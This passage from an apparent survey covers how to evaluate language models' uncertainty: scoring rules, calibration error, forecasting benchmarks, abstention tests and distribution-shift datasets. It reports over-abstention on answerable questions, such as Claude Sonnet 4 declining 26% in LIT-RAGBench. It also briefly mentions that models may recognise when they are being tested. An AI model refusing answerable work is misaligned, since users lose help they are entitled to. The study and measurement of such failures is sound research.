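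The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals $-\ln r$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When $q = 0.7$, the expected score is 0.61 for an honest report, 1.39 for a report of 0.99, and infinite for a report of 1.0, because the event may not happen. The Brier score for a question is never more than 1. The logarithmic score also penalizes errors about rare events more heavily than errors of the same size near 50%. Saying 5% when the true chance is 1% and saying 54% when it is 50% add the same amount to the expected Brier score, but the first error adds almost eight times as much as the second to the expected logarithmic score.

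The Brier score has a close relation to the abstention tests described earlier. Suppose a system answers whenever $r$ is above a threshold $t$, and earns 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^r o\,dt + \int_r^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + o - (r-o)^2\right).$$

For a given set of answers, then, the system with the lowest Brier score also does best on average across all thresholds.

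### Calibration is not enough

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of its 80%-confident answers right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

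$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and 0, so the ECE is 15 points. Some benchmarks report a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root. Here it is about 21 points.

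A model can get a perfect ECE without knowing anything about individual questions. If it is right 60% of the time and states 60% on every question, its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives the user no help in deciding which answers to check. A second model, also right 60% of the time overall, says 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right exactly that often. Its ECE is zero too. The Brier score does tell them apart, at 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. When all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence,

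$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}.$$

Both models have no miscalibration and a base uncertainty of 0.24. Resolution, which measures how well a model separates likelier answers from less likely ones, is 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second.

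The last term makes Brier scores from different question sets hard to compare. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without reading the questions, so a low score alone does not show how much a model used the information in each question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' scores with the score of a base-rate forecast.

### What language models' confidence is worth

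A language model can express confidence through the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) or by writing a percentage when asked. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so the tester can read the model's confidence from the probability of that letter's token.

By that measure, models trained only to predict text did well in early tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that in almost all cases calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size and capability. Models tuned for chat did worse. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five datasets and found that they were consistently overconfident and that the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

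The token probabilities were still informative. Plaut and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 52% for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, and 86% for the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo, and it correlated strongly with accuracy. A model that gives 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones would score 100% on this measure despite being badly calibrated. The researchers used only 20 labeled questions to choose a probability cutoff below which the model should abstain. Abstaining below that cutoff improved scores substantially when wrong answers lost one or two points.

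A later version of the study covered 15 models and included base models, which have had no chat tuning. Plaut reports that only the base models were well calibrated, but that token probabilities predicted correctness in both base and chat models. This suggests that chat tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Chat models of that period also did badly when the prompt contained everything needed to work out the odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), a crude rule that put 70% on whichever option had the larger number beat every model tested.

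For newer models, the most widely reported calibration figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions mentioned earlier. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the procedure. Models are prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the benchmark reports the RMS calibration error. The first three rows below come from that paper. The rest are Scale AI results as of 18 February 2026, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is roughly the error a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

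| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |

Calibration error has fallen partly because models have become more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got far more questions right than GPT-5 but had the same calibration error, only four points lower than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were about equally accurate, so the 17-point gap in their calibration error reflects how well their stated confidence matched their results. Any of these models could have brought its error close to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

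The way the benchmark's makers chose the questions also inflates the error. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and rejected the questions the models could answer. A perfectly calibrated model gets one in five of its 80%-confident answers wrong, and if a tester keeps only the questions it got wrong, it looks 80 points overconfident. This affects the older models most, since the newer ones played no part in the selection. Wrong answer keys also inflate the error, because a model that is rightly confident in its answer is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

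### Questions about the future

Forecasting is a natural environment for testing uncertainty under distribution shift. Any fixed answer key can leak into training data, but a model can't have memorized the answer to a question about next month's interest rate. Such a question also concerns a time after the model's training data ends, when the world may have changed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 prediction-market questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

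ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects questions and results every night and regularly draws a new round of questions, according to Epoch AI. Its "dataset" questions come from templates filled with data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Each forecast receives a Brier score when its question resolves, and the two kinds of question count equally toward the overall score.

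Forecasters answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. It then converts the adjusted scores to a "Brier Index", on which a perfect forecaster gets 100% and one who always says 50% gets 50%. The published Brier scores and index values fit the formula $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the adjusted Brier score. For example, a score of 0.039 becomes 80.3%.

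The human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They still led every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

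"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The one-sided p-value, which is small when the data clearly favor the humans, was 0.41 for Cassi's system but only about 0.15 for the others, so a modest human lead over those remains plausible. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. Good Judgment makes this objection in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

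The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August, including first. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) takes the view that AI now matches or beats human forecasters on traditional questions, and asks how far this success extends to other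 kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

These results are weaker evidence of whether a model can recognize its own limits. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. Searching is a sensible response to uncertainty that more information can remove, but the final score doesn't show which part of the system recognized the need for it. A system can also copy other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers on GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The copied probabilities were decent, but GPT-4.5 could have produced them without any knowledge of the events.

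### Slow answers, few events and leaks

Forecasts of real events can't be scored until the events resolve. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, because a reliable estimate takes about that long. Some of its questions run for ten years, so those resolved so far are mostly short-term. An earlier, preliminary ranking uses only dataset questions. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in the preliminary ranking in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below it by April.

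Reversals like this can easily happen in small samples. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Over 50 independent questions, the overconfident forecaster wins if at least 38 of the events happen, which has a 22% chance. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error at about 340 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation, in which a noisier forecaster wins a 50-question tournament 24% of the time. Real questions are often less informative than independent ones, because many can depend on the same election or war.

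A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) warn in *ForecastBench-Sim* that the model may have seen the outcome in training, and that in a competition nobody can rely on developers' reported cutoff dates. Even when a search engine is restricted to older pages, its results can still contain later information.

Lee and colleagues get immediate results without leaks by asking about simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, such as the city-building game Micropolis, give the model a written report on its state and ask what will happen next. Then they run the simulation 1,000 times from that point with different random seeds. They take the share of runs in which an event occurs as its true probability $q$ and score a forecast $f$ by $(f-q)^2$. This is the expected Brier score minus $q(1-q)$, the part due to chance,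 which no forecaster could avoid. Real events happen only once, so a real-world benchmark can't separate forecast error from chance.

All 24 models tested overestimated rare events. In Micropolis, each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30% for events with an average chance of 1.5%. Some overestimation is expected even from a calibrated forecaster, because the researchers picked these questions for their low $q$, which the models could not see. More capable models overestimated less. The researchers ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so the results probably understate how well the same models can forecast with more reasoning.

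### When the mix of questions changes

A model's calibration depends on the mix of questions it is asked. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, and gets 95% of the first kind right and 45% of the second. If nine in ten questions are of the first kind, it is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 90%. If the mix becomes half and half, it is right only 70% of the time but still states 90%. No test on the original mix would reveal the problem, and neither would a proper scoring rule, since 90% was the best answer the model could give there. Moon's confidence correction, which failed on more obscure trivia, is a real example.

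In the city simulation Micropolis, 17 of the 24 models beat a baseline that used only how often similar events happened in other cities, on questions with middling odds. On such questions in the strategy game FreeCiv, none beat the equivalent baseline. The FreeCiv reports stopped at turn 60, before most of the growth and almost all of the captures of cities, so the history they gave was a poor guide to what followed, and the models' forecasts did not account for this. For quantities such as these, Lee and colleagues asked for a value that the outcome had a 75% chance of staying below. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' values 56% of the time on average, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecaster. The same error appeared in forecasts of real measles cases in the United States between 1928 and 1962, where outcomes exceeded the forecast value 82% of the time at 20 weeks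 ahead.

Live forecasting benchmarks can show whether a system's confidence falls when the world changes, but only if a change happens to occur during the test. Over a few weeks, most interest rates and conflicts carry on much as before, so a system that assumes they will does well. A designer who wants to test this deliberately has to introduce a change and compare calibration before and after. Lee and colleagues suggest doing so by withholding some of a simulator's rules and seeing whether a model can work out how the unfamiliar world behaves.

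## Question sets in which some questions should not be answered

On the quiz with only familiar questions, the penalty for wrong answers made no difference because neither system gave any. A system that answers everything and is right on a share $a$ of the questions can gain at most $L(1-a)$ points per question by abstaining, and it gains that much only if it abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong. With $L = 1$ and a system that is right 98% of the time, the maximum gain is 2 points per 100 questions. If half the questions have no answer, the maximum is at least 50 points. A test of abstention therefore needs many questions that the system should decline.

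### Kinds of question that call for abstention

| Kind | Example | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | What was the first word a human ever spoke? | Nobody knows |
| Missing information | A vet prescribed my dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give her? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | She won two |
| Outdated fact | Who is the world chess champion? | Name the last known champion and say the title may have changed hands |
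| Fact this model lacks | How much heat does a short ton of coal coke give off, to one decimal place? | "I don't know" |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which also includes questions of personal opinion among those that should not be answered. *AbstentionBench* splits missing information into two kinds. Either the situation described lacks a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight, or it is unclear what the user is asking, as in the earlier question about the first Harry Potter film.

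No system can answer the first three kinds from the question alone, so a test writer can label them once and reuse the labels. Unsolved scientific problems are risky examples of the first kind because someone may solve them. Whether the last two kinds are answerable depends on the model. A question about coke is a fair test of knowledge if the model has read the right table, and a test of abstention if it hasn't. Outdated facts are a form of concept shift, so nothing in the question reveals the change, and the model has to recognize that this sort of fact goes out of date.

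Some kinds of unanswerable questions are easy to confuse. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about web pages newer than their training data. When the models had no search tool, 32.4% of their responses to the unanswerable questions were "premise denials", which reject something the question takes for granted. With a single round of document retrieval, the share fell to 13.8%. For example, a model asked who won a recent election might reply that there was no such election. Premise denials would earn full marks on a test made up only of questions with false premises.

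### Testing whether models notice a bad question

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention was the right response to at least some questions. They also included mathematics and science problems that give background before the final question, along with unanswerable copies from which they had deleted all the background. The benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, on subjects from geography to medicine.

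A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Asking for details, pointing out a flaw or answering only part of the question all counted. The judge agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

In tests of 20 models, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The more accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing background, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

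In the best-known study, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with versions that had not been trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This training lowered abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. The models often expressed doubt or invented the missing facts in the chain of thought, then gave a definite final answer anyway.

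Two open models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning. The judge's errors also matter if they are more common on long, hedged responses than on short ones. The other models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by now. Researchers have since tested newer models, but on other question sets that measure somewhat different skills.

### Recognizing a flaw and answering anyway

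A model that answers an impossible question may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to find out which. They used mathematics problems, some of which had been made unsolvable in one of five ways, such as deleting a key fact, making it ambiguous or adding an unrealistic condition. They instructed models to use only the information given and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

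Five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters abstained on between 17% and 54% of the spoiled problems. When a model failed, it either made up the information it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated itself until it reached the 10,000-token limit. In one case of repetition, the model kept noting that the problem didn't define the operation ⊗.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had kept repeating itself, the models could then correctly abstain. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate spoiled problems from sound ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models.

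"Err knowingly" is a strong description of this. A probe can pick up any difference between edited and unedited problems, including clumsy wording, so its success doesn't necessarily show that the model understands the problem has no solution. In another test, the models could often explain why a problem was unanswerable, but the request revealed that it was unanswerable. The interruptions are better evidence, because the model had to decide for itself whether to abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that models were less confident in "I don't know" in the failed cases than in the successful ones. That fits a weak suspicion that the problem is broken better than it fits certainty.

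The models' internal signals were still strong enough to use. When the researchers monitored them and prompted the model to abstain at the right moment, the best model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on sound problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. Grading only the final answer would not have revealed this ability.

### Facts that one model lacks

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deals with the last kind of question in the table. Every question has a short, definite answer, so none is unanswerable, but a model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. For instance, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law by adding the court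 and the year of the case. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several leading developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

Models work without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. For the coke question, "24.8" million Btu is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The two main measures are

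$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score uses the error penalty $L = 1$ from earlier. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and measures what share of the remaining responses are wrong answers.

A model can lead on accuracy and still rarely abstain. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, at 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Of the roughly 33 questions in every 100 that the model didn't get right, it got 24 wrong, partially answered about 2 and declined only 7. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. The newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores (right answers minus wrong ones)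 were level.

In October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led at that point with a net score of 48. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led by a wide margin on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. Voss (2026) reports Carbon's rate as 4.2%, the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right.

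The table puts these results on one scale. Where a source gives only rates, the counts follow from the formulas above.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
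| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | at least 45 | at most 2.3 | 4.2% | at least 43 |

Scores have risen a lot in the year since the test came out. At release, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The leading model now scores 67 points more than such a model would.

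Which of the two leading approaches is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of $L$ points per error, Fable 5.2 scores about $79 - 12L$ and Carbon at least $45 - 2.3L$. Fable is ahead at the official penalty of 1, but by a penalty of 4 Carbon is certainly ahead, with at least 36 points to Fable's 31. Someone choosing a model to look up drug doses might reasonably prefer Carbon, even though it gets fewer questions right.

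The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It can be very low for a model that knows almost nothing. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 50%, even though it still gives only 10 wrong answers. Fable 5.2's rate is high partly because it has so few questions left on which to abstain.

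Because of this, a model can lose points on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index by correctly answering a question it had previously declined. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points to the index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. With 79 right and 12 wrong out of 100, Fable 5.2 would earn $7.9 + 5(1 - 12/21) = 10.04$ points. If it correctly answered one of the 9 questions it had declined, it would earn $8.0 + 5(1 - 12/20) = 10.00$. The net score doesn't have this defect and would rise by a point.

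### Conversations with many claims

A grader can mark the single answer to a short factual question, but a summary of the case law on a topic contains many statements, and the system may have good grounds for only some of them. In such a summary, abstaining means leaving out or flagging the doubtful statements.

*HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding. It labels a claim as a hallucination if its reference fails or doesn't support the content, so citing a real court case for something that isn't in it counts against the model, just as citing an invented case does. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. These percentages aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's, which leave correct answers out of the denominator.

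Searching removed perhaps half of the errors, but the model still has to detect when the search has not found what it needs. Later turns of a conversation are also harder, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from. On the benchmark, the hallucination rate depended on the turn's position in the conversation, the model's capability and the amount of reasoning.

HalluHard shows how often models make errors in realistic work, but it is less useful for judging whether they abstain well, because a model could lower its error rate by saying less. To detect that, a test also has to measure what cautious responses leave out.

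### How many questions should be unanswerable

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer to an answerable question and one for abstaining on an unanswerable one. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable, a system that always abstains scores $u$. A system that never abstains and gets a share $a$ of the answerable questions right scores $a(1-u)$. The two come out equal when

$$u = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

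For $a = 0.8$ this is 44%, so a test with that share favors neither lazy strategy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test using images and text, has close to this share, with about 45% of its questions unanswerable. It reports accuracy on the answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which shows whether a poor model abstains too little or too much.

People probably ask unanswerable questions less often than that, which would lower the share of a system's abstentions that are justified. Suppose a system abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and, by mistake, on 10% of answerable ones. In a test of 1,000 questions with 450 unanswerable, it abstains correctly 405 times and wrongly 55 times, so 88% of its abstentions are justified. If 50 of the 1,000 are unanswerable, it abstains correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times, so 32% are justified, even though its two abstention rates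 are the same. This is the label shift of the pneumonia example, and it is a good reason to publish the two rates along with any combined score.

### Matched pairs and excessive abstention

A designer can ask the same question with and without a flaw to find out whether a model abstains because of the flaw or just abstains often. A model that abstains at random will do so equally often on both versions, whatever its abstention rate.

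*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version included the correct answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer. With the correct answer present, the abstention rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions and the Claude models on 36% to 49%. Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8).

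Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct answer, but the matched questions show that it would have declined most of them anyway, so the 74% overstates how well it noticed that the answer was missing. Declining them wasn't necessarily wrong, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that it is missing and should abstain on both versions. One way to separate ignorance from excessive caution is to make the model answer the questions it declined, as in the rerun of SimpleQA described earlier. If it gets many of them right, it was abstaining too much.

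Excessive abstention is easier to identify when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gives models a set of documents and asks questions about them in Japanese and English. It counts an over-abstention whenever a model declines to answer although the documents are sufficient. Averaged over the two languages, Claude Sonnet 4 over-abstained on 26% of the answerable questions, GPT-5 on 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on under 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also notably good at abstaining when it should, and caught every case in which the documents contradicted one another. A test with only flawed questions would not have revealed its over-abstention.

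### Wording that gives nothing away

Matched pairs can introduce cues that reveal which question is unanswerable. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background from a mathematics problem, they often left only a short question about people or objects that had not been introduced. A system could learn to abstain on anything that short without checking whether the information was sufficient. Removing one necessary number and leaving the rest of the story intact makes a harder test, because the system has to work through the problem to find the gap. If an editor rewords only the unanswerable questions, a system could also recognize them by the signs of editing, so it makes sense to edit the answerable ones too, in ways that leave them solvable.

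The way a test offers abstention can also become a cue. If "I don't know" is one of the options in a multiple-choice question, a system can learn to pick that string. Artificial Analysis (2026) now varies the wording of this option across ten alternatives in two of the tests in its Decision Index, one of them a version of AA-Omniscience. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removes the option from an existing benchmark, on the grounds that listing it makes every question formally answerable. The model then has to decline without being offered that option, as it would with a real user. But this makes low abstention harder to interpret, since a model may have taken the list of options as an instruction to choose one.

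A general instruction, such as AA-Omniscience's advice to answer only when confident, indicates that some questions should be declined, a hint that users seldom give. It doesn't reveal which ones, because it accompanies every question. Running the same questions with and without the instruction would show how much of a model's caution depends on it. A model may still recognize that it is being tested, which is a separate problem.

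Finally, the questions labeled unanswerable have to be labeled correctly. DeclineCraft took the questions that models supposedly couldn't answer from pages published after training. Yet GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cutoff was earlier than all of those pages, answered 19.8% of these questions correctly without searching, and GPT-4.1 answered 15.5%. Some answers could presumably be guessed from older knowledge, because a new page may repeat an old fact or report something that everyone expected. A test that gives credit only for abstaining on such questions penalizes a model for knowing the answer. Designers can reduce the problem by testing several models on the questions without search and removing the questions that the models repeatedly answer correctly.

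## Building distribution shift into datasets and games

A distribution shift exists only relative to the data a particular system was trained on, whereas a question that nobody can answer is unanswerable for every system. To build a shift, a designer has to control both the training data and the test, or at least know the training data well. The designer can choose how to split a dataset, and in a game can also choose the rules.

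### Four ways to split a dataset

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a source, such as a hospital | Equipment, procedures, the people in the data | The task and the possible answers |
| Corrupt the inputs | Noise, blur, fog, compression | The objects and their labels |
| Add unknown classes | The right answers, some of which the system has no way to give | The style of the inputs, if the designer is careful |
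| Split by date | Whatever happened to change in the meantime | The task |

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, relies heavily on held-out sources. In one dataset, a model classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain a tumor. It trains on slides from three hospitals and is tested on slides from another. A standard model was right 93% of the time on new patches from the training hospitals but only 70% of the time at the new one. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the model had trained on only three hospitals' methods.

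Later methods closed most of that gap. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022), Kumar, Shen and colleagues got above 95% at the new hospital by starting from a model pretrained on a huge collection of web images. But models still pick up differences between hospitals. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen examined ten models trained on large collections of tissue slides. All ten strongly encoded which medical center a slide came from, and biological features outweighed that signal in only one, and only slightly. A high score at one held-out hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at another.

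Corrupting the inputs gives finer control. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 kinds of object, and applied 15 corruptions such as snow, motion blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They called the result ImageNet-C. The labels stay correct, so this is a clean case of covariate shift. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual summary, the mean corruption error, compares a model's error rate $E$ with that of an old network, AlexNet, on each corruption $c$ over the five strengths $s$:

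$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet's error is set at 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, scored about 77, and its accuracy fell from roughly 76% on clean photographs to 39% on corrupted ones. Meta's DINOv3 (2025), which learned from about 1.7 billion images, has since brought the error down to around 20.

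Both tests are usually scored on accuracy, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that a slide or photograph is unlike its training data. Researchers can test for this by scoring the model's stated probabilities on the same images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues did so in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) and found that calibration steadily worsened as the corruptions grew stronger, whichever method produced the probabilities. Correcting a model's confidence on clean images did little to correct it on corrupted ones, the same failure Moon found years later with trivia questions.

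Adding unknown classes, like the monkey shown to the cat-and-dog classifier, does directly reward a model for recognizing unfamiliar inputs. The designer trains a model on some classes, mixes inputs from other classes into the test, and measures how well a score such as the model's highest probability separates the two groups. However, some inputs labeled unknown may show known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the image sets that researchers used as "unknown" for ImageNet models and found that in some of them, more than half the images contained an object from a known class. A model that confidently named that object was scored as if it had missed an unknown class. If the unknown images come from a different website, a detector can also separate the groups by resolution or compression without recognizing anything about the objects.

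A date split is the most realistic of the four and the hardest to interpret. In one WILDS dataset, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onward. Between those dates, people put up buildings, operators launched new satellites, and the mix of images from each place changed, so covariate, label and concept shift can all be present at once. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

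### When nobody knows what the model trained on

All four methods assume that the designer knows what is in the training set. Most developers of large language models don't disclose their training data, and the data are so broad that an outsider can rarely be sure a given input is missing. Recent image models present the same problem. A photograph with snow drawn over it is unusual for a network trained only on ImageNet, but a billion web images include plenty of real snow, blur and bad compression.

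The improvement on old tests may then come from training data that includes similar examples, rather than from a better response to the unfamiliar. To measure how much does, Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered a public collection of web images until only natural photographs remained, trained models on those, and tested them on drawings and other styles (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They found that a significant part of the performance of models trained on unfiltered images depended on having seen examples of these styles. The experiment was possible because the image collection is public, but nobody outside the company that trained a leading language model can repeat it on that model.

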